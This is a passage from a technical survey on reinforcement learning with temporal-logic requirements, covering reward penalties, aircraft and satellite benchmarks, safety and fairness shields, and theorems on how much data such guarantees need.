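The left inequality implies that any policy that can stop visiting has a total below −ε/2. The right inequality implies that a policy that keeps visiting loses less than ε/2 to the penalty, so its total stays above −ε/2. The designer can always satisfy both by choosing P and then setting a late enough deadline.

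Zeitler and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there are parameters for which the best policy under the new reward comes within ε of the least upper bound on discounted reward. That policy's total new reward can also be used to tell whether any policy can meet the requirement with probability one. If some policy can, the inequalities imply that the best policy under the new reward does too.

The theorem covers only deterministic policies that use the step count for at most the first k steps, with k below the cut-off, and then always take the same action in the same state. Without this restriction, the agent could work for 1,000 steps, stay in I until its obligation ended, and then return to W forever. That would violate the requirement and earn slightly more than staying in I. The theorem also applies only to discounted reward, so the best policy may still have a low average reward.

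### The penalty used in training

For the training runs, Zeitler and colleagues reused the earlier penalty for safety violations, with the maximum episode length T in place of the number of states:

$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T}}.$$

The agent receives the penalty for a safety violation, or at step T if it has not met the rest of the requirement. In the aircraft tests, r_max is 1, γ is 0.995 and T is 400, which gives a penalty of about −1,485. Discounted over 400 steps, the penalty is worth −200, while the ordinary reward in an episode is worth at most 173. A policy that always misses its target therefore does worse than any policy that always succeeds.

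The penalty can be too small to prevent rare failures. A policy that misses its target in one episode out of 100 loses only about 2 units on average, so the learner should accept that risk for 3 units of extra reward. The theorem rules this out by making the penalty large enough for the smallest possible failure probability, but the practical formula omits that probability. The networks also receive the elapsed time as input throughout the episode, so they can treat late steps differently. For these two reasons, the theorem doesn't cover the trained policies, and the evidence for them has to come from tests.

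### Three aircraft tasks

In each task, an aircraft follows a leader and chooses at every step between a safe controller and an experimental one. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it uses the experimental controller.

- **Dubins:** keep more than 100 units away from the leader and reach a target region behind it.
- **Dubins+O:** reach a target region after passing two obstacles, without coming too close to them or to the leader.
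- **Fleet:** two aircraft must both enter the same region infinitely often, while keeping apart from each other and from the leader. They can't be there together, so they have to take turns.

Only Fleet has an "infinitely often" requirement. Once both aircraft have entered the region, the episode moves to a success state with a fixed probability; otherwise, both must visit again.

The tests compare four training methods. The baseline is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update. It includes the penalty for safety violations but none for missing the target. The second method is PPO with both penalties. The third uses both penalties with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and encourages varied behaviour. The fourth, constrained policy optimization (CPO), keeps the original reward and is designed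 to hold a separate cost, which is 1 for a violation, below a limit.

Reward in this table is a percentage of the maximum. Success is the percentage of test episodes that met the whole requirement, including safety.

| Training | Dubins reward | Dubins success | Dubins+O reward | Dubins+O success | Fleet reward | Fleet success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, safety penalty only | 78.4 | 2 | 94.3 | 20 | 99.2 | 0 |
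| PPO, both penalties | 53.1 | 100 | 89.2 | 100 | 59.4 | 100 |
| SAC, both penalties | 48.7 | 100 | 92.8 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| CPO | 40.5 | 100 | 24.3 | 0 | 22.6 | 12 |

PPO with both penalties was the only method that succeeded on all three tasks. On Fleet, CPO learned to send both aircraft into the target region, which worked in 12% of episodes and broke the separation rule in the others. SAC settled very early on a policy that, according to Zeitler and colleagues, never sent the aircraft towards the target. They suspect it explored too little. SAC's reward of 100% is hard to reconcile with that description, because the target region defined in their appendix surrounds the point that the experimental controller steers both aircraft towards.

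CPO was at a disadvantage to the others for reasons unrelated to the requirement. It ran more slowly, so it was trained for about 2 million steps instead of 8 million. Its cost limit was also 1, the same as the cost of a violation, which may have been too loose to rule violations out.

### How much of the drop is the price

Adding the penalty for missed targets lowered PPO's reward by 25.3 points on Dubins, 5.1 on Dubins+O and 39.8 on Fleet. These figures compare trained policies, which can fall short of the best possible ones, so they don't measure how much reward an agent must give up to meet the requirement.

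On Dubins+O, SAC also succeeded in every test episode and earned 92.8, so at least 3.6 of the 5.1 points that PPO lost were avoidable. The way Zeitler and colleagues chose policies widened the gaps further. They picked the policy with the highest reward from each baseline run, but the one with the highest success rate from each of the other runs, using reward only to break ties.

Episode length also affects how much reward is lost. A single detour of 40 steps wouldn't change the average reward of an endless run, but it takes up a tenth of a 400-step episode. Fleet also pushes agents to visit often, because they have to reach the success state before the episode ends. If each completed pair of visits had a 10% chance of ending the obligation, they would need 44 pairs to succeed with probability 99%. The "infinitely often" requirement then works much like a minimum visit frequency, which does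 lower the average reward.

The drops in reward also exclude any reward lost to safety, because the baseline already included the safety penalty. Success in every test episode is good evidence that failures are uncommon, but it doesn't prove that the agent meets its specifications with probability one.

### Moving a satellite

The satellite task comes closer to measuring the shortfall alone, because theory gives the minimum energy for the transfer. The satellite must move from one orbit to another using as little thrust as possible and, in one version, stay more than 5 units from an obstacle. A random search would hardly ever hit the target orbit, so Zeitler and colleagues made the penalty for missing it grow with the remaining distance.

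The best trained policy used 57% more energy than the optimum when there was no obstacle and 37% more when there was one. The optimum already meets the requirement to reach the orbit, so the whole 57% excess was avoidable. An obstacle can't reduce the energy a transfer needs, since any route that avoids it is also available when it is absent. A policy with only 37% excess therefore also existed for the task without the obstacle, but training did not find it.

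Zeitler and colleagues report large swings from one stage of training to the next. They think this may be partly because the penalties for thrust are so much smaller than the penalty for failure that a learner trying to avoid failure gets little guidance on saving fuel. If so, a larger penalty for failure discourages it but also makes it harder to learn how to succeed with little fuel.

### Adding the requirement to the reward

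In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) maximise the ordinary reward plus λ times a reward for visiting accepting states. Because these visits are rare early in training, their method, CyclER, also rewards progress towards them. It lists the routes through the automaton that lead to an accepting state. After each attempt, it finds the route on which the agent got furthest and rewards each step along it. An agent that has to visit red, yellow and green regions in turn therefore gets some reward for reaching red, even if it never completes the round.

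In one of the 2024 tests, the agent had to keep visiting three coloured regions while avoiding a blue one, and small bonus regions elsewhere paid the ordinary reward. The result depended sharply on λ:

| λ | Accepting visits per run | Ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

With λ at 200 or below, the agent ignored the requirement. At 300, it made two rounds per run and earned a little over half as much reward. Part of the loss in such tests is again avoidable. An agent trained with CyclER on the requirement alone made 2.2 rounds and earned 27.4, while CyclER's best policy trained on both the requirement and the reward made 2.0 rounds and earned 45.3.

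Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough λ gives the requirement priority if a fixed gap separates the best value for accepting visits from the value of every policy that falls short of it. Even the running example has no such gap once policies can act randomly, because a policy that eventually fails can first make any number of accepting visits, as with eventual discounting. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the designer often can't check this condition, and they tune λ by hand. The method therefore gives no probability-one guarantee for the policies it trains.

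Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the weight automatically. Automata monitor the run and assign a cost to each violation. The weight on violations rises when the expected discounted cost exceeds a budget and falls when it stays below. A positive budget permits some violations by design. The convergence theorem bounds the learner's average distance from a point where small changes bring no improvement, but parts of that bound don't shrink however long training lasts. The method therefore has no probability-one guarantee either.

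In the driving simulator CARLA, the stricter version had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for plain PPO. However, each method had only three training runs, with a spread of about 0.11, and the same results list 154.3 collisions for the stricter version and 8.0 for plain PPO. In a simpler navigation task, both versions hit walls more often than plain PPO, at rates of 4.3% and 4.7% compared with 3.7%.

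*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to a guarantee, though only for tasks of fixed length. It bases the reward on the margin by which a run satisfies the specification. If success is possible from almost every starting state, a policy that maximises this reward succeeds with probability one. In a random environment, this result weakens to a loose bound, because a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin can outscore one that always succeeds by a narrow margin.

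### Keeping safety separate

Other methods learn safety separately from progress. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains one network to estimate progress and another to estimate the lowest safety score that the rest of the run will reach. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated progress among those whose estimated safety score is above a limit.

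They prove that both estimates converge with probability one in a finite MDP, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids violations with probability one. The constraint applies to an expected score, and they recommend a limit of 0. If a safe run scores 1 and an unsafe one −1, an action that leads to a violation 40% of the time has an expected score of 0.2. This is above the limit, so in a random environment the agent may take the action. The progress reward is also an ordinary discounted reward for being in an accepting state, so it has the weaknesses described earlier.

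In the patrol task, simulated robots had to travel repeatedly between two points without entering an obstacle region. An episode counted as a success if the robot completed at least one full loop in 1,000 steps and never entered the region. The success rates were 62.5% for a simple point robot, 82.5% for a quadcopter and 77.5% for a four-legged robot, while both rival methods scored 0%. That is a large improvement, but completing one loop is weak evidence that a robot would visit both points infinitely often.

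*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, a method for training a single network to follow requirements it never saw in training. GenZ-LTL uses the automaton to split a requirement into small tasks of the form "reach this, avoid that", then trains on them one at a time, treating the "avoid" part as a hard constraint. In tests on endless requirements, with episodes ten times as long as in training, it violated the safety part in 0% to 7% of episodes, while two rival methods had rates of up to 40%. GenZ-LTL gives no guarantee, however, and it can fail even on a requirement that is possible to meet, because it picks each small task without planning the whole sequence.

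The same team then built a wider set of tests. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, provide 19 environment variants, including grids, moving robots, a robot arm and groups of robots. They compared five methods and ran three of them on endless requirements. These are some of the violation rates, in per cent of episodes:

| Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, repeated visits | 56 | 37 | 3 |
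| Moving robot, repeated visits | 46 | 34 | 4 |
| Moving robot, eventually stay in a region | 23 | 17 | 4 |
| Robot arm, repeated visits | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Several robots, repeated visits | 27 | 48 | 7 |

GenZ-LTL is the only one of the three that models safety explicitly, and the size of the difference suggests that this helps. But a 4% violation rate is still far from safety with probability one. If each further stretch of the same length carried the same risk, fewer than 2% of runs would still be safe after 100 stretches, and the probability of staying safe forever would be zero.

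SpecRLBench measures violations and counts accepting visits in finite episodes, so it can't certify that an agent meets a requirement over an infinite run. It also can't show how much reward is lost by meeting the requirement, because its environments give no ordinary reward by default. It would be useful to add tasks with a known best reward, as in the satellite example.

Nearly all of these tests use continuous environments. Shao notes that guarantees for learning temporal-logic objectives in such environments remain an open problem. *RECREG* (2026) has the more modest goal of maximising reward while keeping the probability of safety above a chosen threshold. It covers only safety specifications, and a threshold below 1 still permits some unsafe runs.

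## Keeping the requirement while the agent is still learning

Most of the theorems so far describe the policy an agent has after training, not how it behaves during training. Suppose the robot in the running example takes a random action one step in ten. W offers three actions, so each step there leads to H with probability at least 1/30, and the chance of getting through 1,000 such steps without entering H is below 1 in 10^14. Once the robot enters H, it has permanently violated "never visit H", even if its final policy is faultless.

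The same exploration does no harm to "visit I infinitely often", because that requirement doesn't depend on any finite beginning. But exploration can take the agent to a place with no inspection point and no way back, so from its first step the agent must stay in the region where it can still meet the requirement with probability one. And if learning never ends, there is no final policy to check. An agent that keeps revising its estimates might repeatedly conclude that staying in W is best, so it must keep visiting I regardless of those estimates.

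### Two unknown probabilities

Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, designed learners with this property. Their agent knows the states, the actions, which transitions have non-zero probability, and a lower bound π_min on those probabilities. It doesn't know the probabilities themselves, and it learns the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, only by collecting them. The requirement is a parity condition. Every state has a number, and the smallest number that occurs infinitely often must be even. Büchi acceptance is the special case where accepting states have the number 0 and all others have 1.

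In one of their examples, the agent keeps returning to a state where it can play a or b. Action a has some chance of leading to a state that the agent must visit infinitely often, and b has none. Which action earns more depends on two unknown probabilities, x for b and y for a. To put numbers on it, suppose that each try of b pays 1 with probability x and each try of a pays 1 with probability y. The agent does the following:

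1. It tries each action n times and computes estimates of x and y.
2. If a looks at least as good, it plays a forever.
3. If b looks better, it plays b K times, then a once, and repeats this forever.

After 30,000 tries of each action, both estimates are within 0.01 of the true values with probability at least 99%, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average. The agent then picks the worse action only if the two actions' true values differ by at most 0.02. With K = 99, the one dutiful try in each round lowers the average by at most 0.01. So with probability at least 99%, the agent's average per try is within 0.02 of the best.

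In the remaining cases the agent acts on wrong estimates and may lose much more reward. But in either case it plays action *a* infinitely often, and each try has the same non-zero chance of reaching the required state. The agent therefore meets the requirement with probability one even when its estimates are wrong.

### The general method inside one end component

For larger environments, Křetínský and colleagues replace action a with random exploration. Take an end component with n states and at most m actions per state, in which the smallest number is even. The agent explores at random for a fixed time and computes the memoryless policy with the highest average reward in its estimated model. From then on it alternates between following this policy for a long stretch and exploring at random for n steps. Each random stretch reaches the state with the smallest number with probability at least

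$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\min}}{m}\right)^{n},$$

so infinitely many of them do, with probability one.

For any tolerances ε and τ, the designer can compute a finite-memory policy that meets the requirement with probability one and, with probability at least 1 − τ, has an average reward within ε of the best. The bound π_min makes the length of the exploration computable and helps determine how accurate the model must be. Errors of up to επ_min/(24n) in the transition probabilities are small enough. With n = 10 states, π_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.000004. The exploration time in the proof grows exponentially with the number of states, and the paper includes no experiments, so the result is more theoretical than practical.

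With infinite memory, the agent can keep learning by alternating between exploring and following its current best policy, making both phases longer over time. In the same kind of component, it then meets the requirement and earns exactly the best average reward, both with probability one.

### Meeting the requirement on every run

Infinite memory can also strengthen the guarantee from "with probability one" to "on every run", provided that some policy can meet the requirement on every run. Suppose action b leads to a state G with probability x and otherwise to a state B, while action a leads to neither but earns less. The requirement is "G infinitely often, or B only finitely often". Playing a forever meets it on every run, whereas playing b forever meets it with probability one but fails on the run where every try leads to B.

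The agent first estimates the rewards and x. If b looks better, it plays b in longer and longer episodes, and if an episode ever passes without a visit to G, it switches to a for good. Every run meets the requirement, because the agent either visits G in every episode or stops visiting B. If x is at least 0.1, starting with an episode of 51 tries and making each later episode seven tries longer than the last keeps the chance of ever switching below 1%. If the episodes had a fixed length, the agent would eventually switch with probability one, so a bounded counter isn't enough. The two-lamp example at the start uses the same method.

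Křetínský and colleagues prove these guarantees within one end component. "Even" means that the smallest number in the whole component is even. "Mixed" means that it may be odd, but that the smallest number in some smaller component inside it is even.

| Component | Memory | Requirement holds | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | finite | with probability one | within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − τ |
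| Even | infinite | with probability one | the best, with probability one |
| Even | infinite | on every run | the best, with probability at least 1 − τ |
| Mixed | finite | with probability one | within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − τ |
| Mixed | infinite | on every run | within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − τ |

"The best" means something slightly different in each of the last three rows. For even components, it is the highest average reward with no requirement imposed. For mixed components, it is the least upper bound of the average reward over policies that meet the requirement in the stated sense.

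### Why these guarantees can't be stronger

Křetínský and colleagues use examples to show that no learner can do better. An agent with finite memory can store only a bounded amount of data, so there is always some chance that it has misjudged x and y badly. It therefore can't come within ε of the best average with probability one, even with no requirement to satisfy.

A streak of bad luck can prevent the agent from earning the best average on every run. If b always leads to B, the agent has to give up b for good after some finite number of tries. Even if b can succeed, there is a non-zero probability that all those tries fail, and the agent then earns less than the best average forever.

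In mixed components, the average reward an agent can guarantee is limited even if it has infinite memory. For example, suppose a robot has two rooms, each with its own inspection point, and may use the corridor between them only finitely often. It can go back and forth to compare the rooms, but it has to settle in one after collecting a finite amount of data. It may choose the worse room, so it can't be sure of a near-best average. It also can't get the exact best average with high probability, because the rooms may differ by less than its data can show.

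When the environment has several end components, the agent follows a policy that meets the requirement with probability one until it enters a component where it can meet the requirement forever, and then learns there. Given that the agent stays in that component, its average reward is within ε of the component's best with probability at least 1 − τ, but another component might allow a higher average. For example, a robot choosing between a workshop and a yard, whose doors lock behind it, can't find out which gives more reward without locking itself into one of them. Křetínský and colleagues leave open how to choose the component and compare the problem to the Canadian traveller problem, in which a traveller discovers which roads are blocked only on reaching them.

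The version for every run needs more care, because an agent that gives up on reward may leave its component and enter another. If it does, it has to start optimising reward again in the new component. Otherwise, a small fraction of unlucky runs from each of many components could end up in the same one, and most of the runs there might earn too little.

### Safety shields

With a safety specification, enforcement and learning come apart completely. A shield is a component that checks each action at run time and blocks it if it could lead to a violation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one in three steps:

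1. They write the specification as an automaton and describe the environment by an abstraction, a coarse finite model that includes everything the real environment might do.
2. They combine the two into a game. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent picks an action.
3. They compute the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, and permit an action only if it leads to such a state.

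Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3. Meanwhile, the agent learns to save heating energy, which the shield does not take into account.

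As with deletion in advance, the environment and the shield together form an ordinary MDP without the dangerous actions, so learning can proceed separately, and any learning algorithm can explore this MDP freely. But the learner must observe the shield's state. In the tank, for example, it must observe how long ago the valve last moved, because that determines which actions are available.

A shield of this kind also interferes as little as possible, disabling an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026, *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*). This minimal interference depends on requiring safety with probability one. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that if some risk is acceptable, no shield can be both safe and minimally interfering. Suppose the agent's probability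 of dying may be at most 1/2, and it enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a fatal action. An agent that would take it in only one room, whichever room that is, stays within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. The shield sees only the room the agent is in, so it can't tell these agents apart.

Heck and colleagues note that a classical shield may block most actions, because it blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a later violation. In the variant where a robot moving from W to I can end up in H, the shield never allows that move, so a robot that starts in I can leave but can't come back.

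### What it costs to override a trained agent

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or let it choose first and replace any unsafe choice. The second kind works even with a finished policy, but the average reward then depends on which action the shield substitutes. In the running example, an agent trained without a shield learns to settle in H, so in W it always chooses to move there. It averages 1 if the shield substitutes "stay in W", but 0 if the shield substitutes "move to I", because it then returns straight to W and tries to enter H again. Both shields are safe and intervene only when they must. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) points out that minimally intervening shields aren't unique in general, since any safe action can serve as the replacement.

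In a cruise-control task in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), an agent shielded only after training had a cost of 11,371 when the shield chose replacement actions at random. Choosing them to minimise cost lowered this by 5.3%, while choosing them to minimise the number of interventions raised it by 3.7%. An agent trained with the shield in place had a cost of 6,912, which is 39.2% lower than with random replacement. Most of the loss from overriding was therefore avoidable, because it came from training the agent with actions that the shield later blocked.

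More recent tests also support shielding from the start. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent moved along a slippery cliff above lava. With shields that tolerated small risks, it earned high rewards early in training with few violations. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

This division of labour can work in large environments. *Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) combines safety games with a learned model and a search that looks ahead from the current state. Its algorithms handled scheduling problems with 10^20 states.

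### Shields for fairness

A shield for "visit I infinitely often" can't work by blocking violations, because no single action violates that requirement. The designer could turn the requirement into a deadline and have the shield enforce that, but a deadline can itself lower the average reward. Křetínský and colleagues warn that reducing parity requirements to safety requirements can leave a learner arbitrarily far from the best reward.

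Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, instead change the probabilities with which a trained policy chooses its actions. Their shields, called STARs, start from a "strategy template", which an algorithm computes from the requirement and the graph of possible transitions. A template contains three kinds of instruction:

- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take.
- Co-live actions, which it may take only finitely often.
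- Live groups, which are sets of actions. If the agent is infinitely often in a state where a group offers an action, it must take actions from that group infinitely often.

For the running requirement, the move from W to H is unsafe and the move from W to I forms a live group. If the requirement were "from some point on, always be in I", the move from I back to W would also be co-live.

The shield keeps a counter for each co-live action and each live group. Let μ(a) be the probability that the trained policy gives to action a, and let g be a positive number that sets the strength of enforcement. The shield replaces μ(a) with

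$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a)-g\cdot(\text{times } a \text{ has been taken}) & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a)+g\cdot(\text{chances missed since the group's last turn}) & \text{if } a \text{ is in a live group},\end{cases}$$

and leaves other actions alone. It treats negative values as 0 and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is no higher than a small threshold θ and rescales again. A co-live action disappears after about 1/g uses. A neglected live group gains weight until the alternatives fall below θ, and then the agent has to use it.

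Suppose a trained policy in W stays with probability 0.99 and moves to I with probability 0.01, and always comes straight back. With θ = 0.001, the shield has these effects:

| g | Average stay in W | Average reward | Longest possible stay in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 99 steps | 0.980 | unlimited |
| 0.0001 | 65 steps | 0.970 | about 9.9 million steps |
| 0.01 | 12 steps | 0.855 | about 98,900 steps |

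A stronger shield makes visits more frequent but reduces reward. In this example, it also guarantees a visit on every run, though the guaranteed limit is thousands of times longer than a typical stay. The designer can change g while the robot is running, for instance by raising it when the battery is low.

Anand and colleagues prove that every run of the shielded policy meets the requirement if it starts in a state from which the requirement can be met. A second version assumes the environment is random instead of hostile and guarantees the requirement with probability one.

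### Two meanings of minimal interference

Any finite stretch without a visit is harmless, so Anand and colleagues need a new definition of interfering as little as possible, and they offer two. In one, for any finite history length and any ε > 0, the designer can choose g and θ small enough that the shield makes each history of that length that could still lead to success at most ε less likely. In the running example, someone watching the robot's first thousand steps would then hardly notice the shield.

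The other concerns the whole run. At each step, the shield incurs a cost proportional to the distance between the original and altered action probabilities. If the template has only live groups, small enough g and θ keep the expected long-run average of this cost below any chosen ε. The restriction to live groups is necessary because a policy that relies on an unsafe or co-live action has to change permanently, however small g and θ are.

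These results imply bounds on reward. If the requirement is attainable from every state, the shielded policy's discounted reward can be within any ε of the original policy's, because discounted reward depends mostly on the first finitely many steps. For average reward, Anand and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from every state to every other and that the requirement is a Büchi condition, or a parity condition that behaves like one in such an environment. This agrees with the earlier result that rare visits inside a component don't reduce average reward.

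The average-reward theorem is less impressive than it sounds, as the paper acknowledges. The trained policy must give every action positive probability, and in a connected environment such a policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one even without the shield. The shield adds control over how often the visits occur and, in its stricter version, a guarantee on every run. When the environment has several components, the shield can't steer the agent to the most rewarding one because it has no access to the rewards.

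Their main experiment compared the shield with simply adding random actions. They generated 383 grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide, with random walls, a rewarding region and a target region that the robot had to visit infinitely often. The two regions were far apart in 189 grids and close together in 194. They trained a policy on average reward only, then ran it for 100,000 steps on each grid, either with the shield or with extra random actions. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often. The robot with extra random actions wandered all over the grid, and its frequency of visits was always very low. Raising g increased visits and reduced reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the regions were far apart.

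They didn't compare their shield with other published ones, whose software was unavailable. They also applied it to a simulated lunar lander that had learned to land safely, but not necessarily on the pad. The shield was meant to make it land on the pad, but they report no success rate for this test.

### What the shield has to know

Neither kind of shield needs transition probabilities or rewards, but both need a model of which events are possible. As with deletion, a model that leaves out a possible event voids the guarantee, while one that includes impossible events makes a safety shield block actions needlessly. The state must also contain everything that affects safety. Cano and colleagues point out that a car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast. If the model records only positions, a shield must store one past position to enforce limits on speed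 and two to enforce limits on acceleration, and they prove that storing fewer isn't enough.

Fairness shields are more vulnerable to errors in the model because they depend on the agent being able to make progress as well as avoid danger. If the door to I jams, raising the probability that the agent tries it doesn't help. When a fault is reported, STARs can mark the action as unsafe and adjust the template, provided the requirement can still be met. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield whose specification is revised when the environment breaks the shield's assumptions, with the agent's goals weakened only when necessary. In a mine-pump model and the Atari game Seaquest, the shielded agents complied perfectly with the specification and earned near-optimal reward.

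If nobody can supply the model, the agent has to learn it, and the guarantee holds only with some level of confidence. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from a learned model with a margin of error around each probability. This shield keeps the agent safe with high confidence both during and after learning. In the paper's tests, agents could violate safety when their shields treated the estimated probabilities as exact.

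## How much data a guarantee needs, and how to check a finished policy

Suppose the robot in the running example has to learn from experience which moves are possible. In one environment the move from W to I always works, while in another the robot slips into H with probability p. Going back and forth between W and I meets the requirement on every run in the first environment, but in the second it eventually leads the robot into H with probability one. The best the robot can do from W in the second environment is to move to I once and stay there, which succeeds with probability 1 − p.

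If each move slips with probability p, the chance that N moves show no slip is (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million, a million moves show no slip with probability 37%, and it takes about three million to bring that below 5%. More data can't rule out slips, because p could be smaller still. Without some prior knowledge of the environment, no finite amount of experience can establish that a policy meets the requirement with probability one.

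### Why an approximate guarantee is also out of reach

In this example a cautious learner could still do well by staying in I after its first visit, but in other environments caution doesn't help. The usual standard for learning from finite data is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. The algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

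Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, rule this out with a pair of environments. An agent waits in a room with two buttons. In one environment, the left button opens a door to the goal with probability p at each press, and the right button opens a door to a dead end with the same probability. In the other environment the buttons are swapped. Always pressing the correct button reaches the goal with probability one. But an agent that has never seen a door open can only guess, so in at least one of the environments it is right at most half the time. The number of samples N must therefore satisfy

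$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever p is, so no formula based on their size can give a sufficient number of samples.

Their theorem shows that any formula of linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable in every environment exactly when a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. "Visit I within the first 200 steps" meets this condition, but "visit I in every 200 consecutive steps" doesn't, because a violation can come at any time. G a (a always holds), F a (a eventually holds) and GF a (a holds infinitely often) don't meet it either. Access to a simulator that can sample any state and action doesn't make these formulas PAC-learnable.

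The result extends to GF I if we label the waiting room and the goal as inspection points and the dead end as W. While the agent waits, it keeps visiting an inspection point, so it appears to meet the requirement. With probability one it eventually leaves the room, and whether it meets the requirement then depends on whether it reaches the goal or the dead end. Yang and colleagues prove that every formula outside the learnable class permits a similar construction.

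Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved independently that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. Under their definition, an algorithm may revise its policy forever, but with high probability at most N of the policies it produces are bad. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms and can move permanently to the other. In one of the rooms, it falls into a hazard with probability δ at each step, but it doesn't know which room that is. No policy is near-optimal in both cases. For any N, we can pick a δ so small that the agent probably sees no accident in 2N + 1 steps and so can't tell the two cases apart. If N is one million, a δ of 5 in 100 million gives a 90% chance of seeing no accident. At most N of the first 2N + 1 policies may be bad in each case, so at least one would have to be good in both,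 which is impossible.

The same proof can be adapted to the specification "reach the target once". It also shows that no PAC algorithm exists for average reward, because safety can be expressed as an average reward by giving 1 per step in safe states and 0 after an accident.

These theorems already allow the policy to fall short by ε, so they still apply if we accept 99% instead of probability one. They don't apply to the discounted schemes with fixed parameters, because those schemes solve a different problem. Yang and colleagues conjecture that such relaxed objectives are PAC-learnable, but how closely a given discount factor matches the original requirement still depends on the unknown probabilities. In Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, algorithms from several groups, including those of Hahn and Bozkurt, needed many more samples as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

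### What a known settling time buys

A guarantee becomes possible if the learner knows how long it has to watch. Under a fixed memoryless policy, a run eventually settles in a final component, a set of states that it can't leave and each of which it visits again and again. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) defines a policy's settling time as the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state of some final component twice. The settling time T of an MDP is the largest settling time over all deterministic memoryless policies on the product.

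Given T, their algorithm doesn't need to know which transitions are possible:

1. Pretend that every state-action pair with fewer than k samples leads straight to success.
2. Compute the best policy for this optimistic model.
3. Follow the policy for T steps from the starting state and record what happens.
4. Stop if every pair that could matter within T steps has k samples. Otherwise return to step 2.

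The optimism makes the agent explore. If a policy looks good only because some pair has too few samples, following it soon produces the missing samples. With a suitable k, the final policy achieves a probability within 6ε of the best, with confidence 1 − δ. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

The bound is polynomial but large. One of the 2023 tests used a small grid in which the agent had to keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10. For these values, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair, or 3.4 billion in all, to get within 0.3 of the best probability. The run took about 40 minutes. Perez and colleagues never saw the algorithm return a suboptimal policy, and they suggest the required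 k may be larger than necessary.

A user who doesn't know T can bound it from the smallest non-zero transition probability, p_min:

$$T\ \le\ 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

For the same grid, where p_min is 0.2, this gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19. The bound assumes that the agent must complete one particular path through all the states without deviating, which is far too pessimistic for most environments.

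### Learning the end components first

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, come much closer to the smallest possible number of samples. They assume a simulator that can sample any state and action, and they describe the environment by two numbers:

- p is a lower bound on the non-zero probabilities of transitions inside maximal end components.
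- B is an upper bound on the expected number of steps before a run settles, over all deterministic memoryless policies and starting states.

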